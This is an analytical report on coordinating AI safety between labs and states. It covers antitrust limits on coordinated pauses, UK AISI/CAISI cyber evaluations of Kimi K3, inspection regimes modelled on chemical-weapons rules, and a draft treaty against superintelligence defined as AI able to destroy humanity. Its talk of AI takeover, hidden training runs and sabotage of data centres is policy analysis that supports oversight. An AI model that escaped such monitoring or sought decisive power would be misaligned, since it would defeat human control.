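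Restricting one model may achieve little if competitors are about to release equally dangerous ones. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes a scheme for this problem called *coordinated pausing*, which Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. When a model fails a set of dangerous-capability tests, its developer stops training it and pauses the development and release of similar models. Other developers hear about the result and pause their own similar models, and nobody publishes related research. The developers investigate the capability, add precautions, and resume work only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

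A coordinated pause increases the loss from a mistake. If five developers each lose *C* and the pause still prevents only 9*C* of harm, the threshold for acting rises from 10% to 36%. The pause may prevent more harm if all five models are close to the same capability, but the developers would have to check. It would be sensible for each developer to run the test that the first model failed and pause only if its own model also fails.

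The scheme also creates a problem under US competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as a bare promise by competitors to produce less, as illegal *per se*, which means that no justification will save them. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Alaga and Schuett suggested four versions of their scheme, and Felstead assesses the legal risk of each:

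| Version | How it works | Risk under US competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to pause when one of their models fails | Considerable, because a court may treat it as an agreement to restrict output |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | Still significant, though independent and objective tests would help in court |
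| Legal requirement | A law or regulation makes developers pause | None for a pause that complies with it |

Existing protections offer limited help. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act makes courts apply the rule of reason to joint research, and can limit damages to the actual loss rather than three times that amount. But it excludes agreements that restrict the sale of a product, so it may not cover a pause. Felstead would add a narrow exception for pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a plan, but a favourable answer doesn't prevent the department or private parties from suing later.

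On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits. According to Holland & Knight, these could include checkpoints requiring a model that could exploit software flaws at a certain rate to meet set alignment standards before its developer went further. Amodei acknowledged that some coordination would need government support. By 21 September, a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow down, at the possible expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)).

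The companies haven't agreed on whether they need an antitrust exemption. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that Anthropic proposed a limited waiver, while OpenAI's Chris Lehane thought the companies could work together on safety without one. Enforcers are sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also quotes Stanley Woodward, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust work, as offering to meet any developer with a concern.

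Lawyers disagree about whether a court could count safety as a benefit. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition (Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*). One of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) objects that a 1978 Supreme Court decision arguably prevents courts from weighing harm to competition against benefits unrelated to it. Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption, but many wanted the agencies to publish guidance, which would be useful but wouldn't bind the judge in a private lawsuit.

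Under competition law, sharing evidence is much safer for developers than agreeing on a pace of development. In 2014, US antitrust agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law if companies designed the exchange properly. A Mondaq article describes this as a useful model for reports about AI vulnerabilities and incidents, but not for discussions of release dates or training investment. A developer could therefore probably warn others about a capability and explain how to test for it, as long as it didn't ask them when they planned to launch.

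Current arrangements mostly stay on the safer side of that line. In November 2026, six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies promised some independent testing, early warnings, and shutdowns of their systems when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta, the United States and China hadn't signed, and that nobody had explained how to enforce the promises. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also working on a standards body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it is modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers.

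Such a body should set minimum standards and leave its members free to exceed them. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers that agreed on a maximum level of safety testing could face similar penalties.

An oversight body can make joint action legally safer by acting as an intermediary between the companies. Whoever finds the capability submits the evidence to the body, which checks it and sends the other developers a description of the capability and the test. Each developer tests its own model, reports the result only to the body, and decides independently whether to pause. If every developer has to pause, the government orders it, and complying with a valid legal requirement doesn't violate competition law. The government needs the legal power to issue such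 an order, which the US executive order of 2 June didn't create.

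## Submitting evidence about a model in another country

A government can order its own companies to pause, but not a company abroad. Suppose an intelligence service intercepts a message suggesting that a laboratory in a rival country has an unreleased model that can shut down power stations. The service can't run the model to check. If it publishes the message, the rival will learn which line was tapped and stop using that line. The two governments also have no court or agency that both must obey, so there may be no one to act on even a well-documented complaint.

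### Testing open-weight models from abroad

The first of these problems largely disappears if the model is open-weight, because a foreign government can download and test it without spies or permission. Several of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, and CAISI has published evaluations of them.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, although officials had reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing evaluations. The two institutes tested K3 on the 32-step network attack that UK AISI had used on Claude Mythos Preview. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and averaged 17 steps. The strongest US models averaged 28.5, and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking in June, averaged 11. One success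 in ten gives a Wilson interval of about 2% to 40% for the success rate, so the average number of steps is the more useful result.

The institutes also tested K3 on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest US models did so in about 20 of the tasks.

These figures compare what the models can do, not how useful they would be to a criminal, because the institutes tested the closed US models with their safeguards disabled. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, so a criminal might get more help from K3 than from a stronger US model that refuses.

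If the result had been alarming, the institutes could only have appealed to Moonshot or Beijing in the four days before the weights came out. UK AISI and CAISI also ran only some of their usual tests because of the way K3 was hosted. Testers can examine an open-weight model most thoroughly once they have the weights, but by then the weights are public.

Other people can at least check the tester's work. In April 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own technical paper puts the gap at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. A laboratory in a third country could run the model and make its own estimate. Neither existing estimate shows whether V4 can do anything dangerous, since a model eight months behind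 the frontier can still be capable of breaking into a hospital's computer systems.

The American evaluations also mix safety with commercial rivalry. CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, was worse at hacking than leading US models, but also that it was heavily censored in Chinese and had few downloads. An evaluation of three older DeepSeek models found them behind American ones on performance, cost, security and adoption (Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*). The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, has good reasons to study all this, but a Chinese official could fairly suspect that the tester wants American products to win. The department also writes the export controls. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that on 16 November the department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and that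 China's foreign and commerce ministries objected (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

An American finding about a Chinese model would be more persuasive if the testers left market share out of their report, published the tasks that are safe to publish, and invited a Chinese laboratory to repeat the tests. Testing jointly with Britain helps only a little, because Britain is an American ally.

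China can't easily test American models in the same way. The strongest ones are closed, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer theirs in China. Even allies may have to wait for access, as Britain did when the White House asked developers to let American agencies test first. A government that tests a closed foreign model through the developer's servers also reveals its questions to the developer, and may learn nothing about the version the developer keeps for internal use.

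### Iraq in February 2003

Evidence about a secret model in a rival country would probably come from intelligence. The best-known attempt to put intelligence before an international body was on 5 February 2003, when the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. He played intercepted conversations, showed satellite photographs and described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons.

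The Council had inspectors in Iraq who could check this. Resolution 1441, adopted three months earlier, asked governments to give the inspectors information and suggest sites to visit. On 14 February Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, told the Council that the movement of munitions Powell had pointed to in the photographs could just as easily have been routine. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported that his inspectors had found no plausible sign of a revived nuclear programme. Blix said the remaining work would take months. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and their search teams found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

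The governments that had submitted the evidence did not wait for the answer. Submitting evidence protects nobody if the accuser has already decided to act, or treats each failed search as proof that the accused is hiding things better.

The case also shows which kinds of intelligence an outside body can check. The United States had given ElBaradei's agency documents about a supposed Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger, which Powell left out of his speech. With the papers in hand, the agency established within weeks that they were not authentic. The main source for the mobile laboratories was an Iraqi engineer in Germany, whom the CIA had not been able to question before the speech. He later admitted that he had lied. The Council heard a confident summary of his story and had no way to test it.

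A state that wants to protect its source should therefore try to submit information that others can check without knowing the source. In the power-station example, it could keep the intercepted message secret and give inspectors the address of the data centre, the approximate date of the training run and a test for the claimed ability.

Inspecting an AI model would differ from the weapons inspections in Iraq in two ways. First, Iraq was under binding Security Council orders to admit inspectors. No state has a similar duty for AI, and the United States and China could each veto a resolution creating one. Second, a claim about a model could be easier to settle. The inspectors in Iraq were looking for weapons that didn't exist, and they could never search everywhere. If the claim is that a particular model can attack a power station, one sound test in a simulation could confirm it, provided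 the inspectors can run the model.

### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a procedure for getting inspectors into a suspected site quickly. A member state with doubts about another should normally question it first, and the other state has ten days to answer. But the state with doubts may demand a *challenge inspection* at any time. It sends the request to the 41-member Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and to the organisation's Director-General. The request must identify the site, the rule the requesting state thinks the other has broken, and the information behind the suspicion.

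The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all the Council's members (31) vote against it within 12 hours. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. Under these rules, an accuser needs only a serious suspicion to get inspectors sent.

The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival. It can then argue about the boundaries of the site, but must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. Under *managed access*, the state can protect its secrets during the visit. Staff may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may limit chemical analysis to checking whether particular banned substances are present, or ask the inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random. A state that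 withholds something must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that what it withheld is unrelated to the suspicion. After the inspectors report, the Council considers whether the accused broke the rules and whether the accuser abused the procedure. An accuser that abused it may have to pay some of the costs.

No state used the procedure in the Convention's first 25 years. It may still have deterred some cheating, but governments may also have held back for fear that a request would reveal what their spies knew or that the inspectors would find nothing.

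The time limits suit chemical plants, which are hard to move and may leave traces. With notice and negotiation, a state could have five days before inspectors enter the site. According to *The Closing Window*, the largest open models have about one terabyte of weights, which someone could copy over a one-gigabit connection in just over two hours. The state could then delete the original, and inspectors would find an empty disk. Even if the state deleted every copy, it might have no way to prove it.

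Managed access is also a problem for AI inspections, because it lets a chemical plant log off its computers, which an AI inspector would need to examine. A sealed chip that releases only an agreed test result could serve the same purpose as the restricted chemical analysis, if both states trusted the chip. Inspectors would also need an agreed list of dangerous capabilities to test for, like the Convention's lists of chemicals.

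Inspectors have a much better chance of catching a large training run than of finding the model it produced, because chips are much easier to find than weights. *The Closing Window* estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, although the finished model can run on a small cluster. States may still refuse access to military data centres, even if they have nothing to hide there. As a last resort, a state could switch off its chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but it would lose all the useful work the chips were doing.

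### The draft agreement on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, proposes a treaty focused on chips. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from creating *artificial superintelligence*, which it defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would set policy, and a Coalition Technical Body would receive most of the evidence.

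| What a state submits to the Technical Body | When |
|---|---|
| Code, data and expected computation for any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations | Before the run starts |
| Saved versions of the model from such a run | On request |
| A report of any run it discovers above the thresholds, which it must also halt | On discovery |
| A register of every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips | Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, then at least every 90 days |
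| Notice of a planned transfer of AI chips | At least 14 days before |

The treaty bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who must be physically present. If the Technical Body sees worrying capabilities or behaviour during a run, it can order a pause. Scher and colleagues say that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations. At that speed, the same chips would need almost two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, which explains why the treaty can leave small clusters unmonitored.

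If development breaks the limits without the Technical Body's authorisation, the treaty presumes that the developer is trying to create superintelligence. The accuser therefore needs evidence of an illegal training run, such as satellite images of a hidden data centre or a whistleblower's records, but doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous. This makes violations easier to prove, but it also means that training a harmless model would be a violation if the developer used too much computing power. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities, but they point out that nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

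A state that suspects a hidden site needs the Executive Council's approval for a challenge inspection. The draft models these inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but its voting rule is almost the reverse. Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" Council decisions. If approving an inspection is such a decision, as seems likely, China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Each can also veto decisions of the Technical Body, apparently including an order to pause one of its own runs. The two countries would probably not sign an agreement without this protection, but it makes the procedure strongest against other states and means that China and the United States would have to rely on their own intelligence about each other.

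The draft also covers cases where inspections and consultation fail. Article I requires states to use the dispute process in Article XI to avoid unnecessary "Protective Actions", which are covered in Article XII. Enforcement starts with diplomacy and sanctions, and states may then use other means to disrupt or slow the project. Article III lists approving inspections among the Council's powers, but not approving protective actions.

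The same article lets the head of the Technical Body immediately tighten the computing thresholds, the permitted cluster size or the limits on research if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, and either founding member can refuse. This is a sensible provisional measure for a sudden advance in training methods, but it doesn't settle how certain a state must be before it attacks a data centre. Even in a hurry, a state could give its evidence to the Technical Body when it acts, so that others can judge afterwards whether it was right.

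Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this treaty does not exist. They suggest working toward the treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a world in which states wouldn't need to submit evidence to anyone. They argue that a state trying to gain decisive power through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, a situation they call *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would start by spying and could go on to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centres. If every government believes this will happen, none should try to race ahead.

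Evidence still matters here, but it only has to convince the state that is considering sabotage. Its intelligence service learns about a project, and its leaders judge the danger and act without asking the accused for an explanation. If the service has mistaken a large weather model for an attempt to build superintelligence, outsiders, including the engineers who run the model, might not learn of the mistake until the data centre has failed.

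Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have a serious answer to this, which is that no impartial body exists today and a state that waits for one may wait too long. Deterrence also works without proof if the threat alone makes governments hold back. The three recognise the danger of misjudgement and suggest that states make their intentions clearer to each other, build data centres away from cities, and perhaps use AI inspectors that examine a site and report only whether it complies.

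The last suggestion is worth taking further, because sabotage is a poor response to uncertain evidence. Under the rule for acting under uncertainty, the harm from a mistake would include retaliation and possibly war, so the required probability should be high. Secrecy also removes the checks that might raise the estimated probability to that level. A state that expects sabotage has good reason to hide its projects, which makes its rivals' evidence worse. A government whose computers fail may not be able to tell whether a rival was trying to restrain its AI development or preparing an invasion.

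The draft treaty also allows for force. It would gather chips into known places partly because those places are easier to watch and disable. The main difference is that states would already have declared what they were doing, so others could check a suspicion against those declarations. Governments that prefer deterrence could adopt declarations without the ban, by exchanging lists of large data centres and agreeing to ask for an explanation before disabling one.

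### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The two governments with the most advanced AI have started talking about its risks. China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, held trade talks in New York on 20 September 2026, according to Caixin's *中美经贸磋商在纽约举行 并就人工智能问题举行对话* (2026). The talks included a first conversation about AI, which China's commerce ministry confirmed in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

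Trump and Xi Jinping held a summit days later, after which both governments announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical, but the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI".

The dialogue had therefore met once before its formal announcement. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's UDN, dates the next round to 27 November. As far as public reporting shows, neither government has described that round's results, and nobody has sent a warning or evidence file through the channel.

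The channel may not be working yet. In a November speech, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing it, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

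Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this, so anyone accusing either country of breaking the agreement would have no written promise to cite.

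Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to handle events such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, or an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other. He also suggested dedicated technical staff. Mandatory reporting would be a big change for the United States, which has no general federal duty of this kind. If companies report incidents as late as OpenAI did to Australia, Washington can't warn Beijing promptly.

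A channel for incidents would also not cover the intercepted message about the power-station model, because no attack has happened yet. Bessent said in his speech that he expects the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Agreeing on how to test models would make a later accusation easier to check, though it would not oblige either side to test a particular model or share the result.

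American and Chinese testers could begin with Kimi K3, a model that both can already run. Each side could give it the 41 public ExploitBench tasks, with the same tools and budget, and the two could then compare logs. Neither would have to reveal a source or hand over a closed model. If their scores differed, they could practise finding out why before they had to do it during a crisis.
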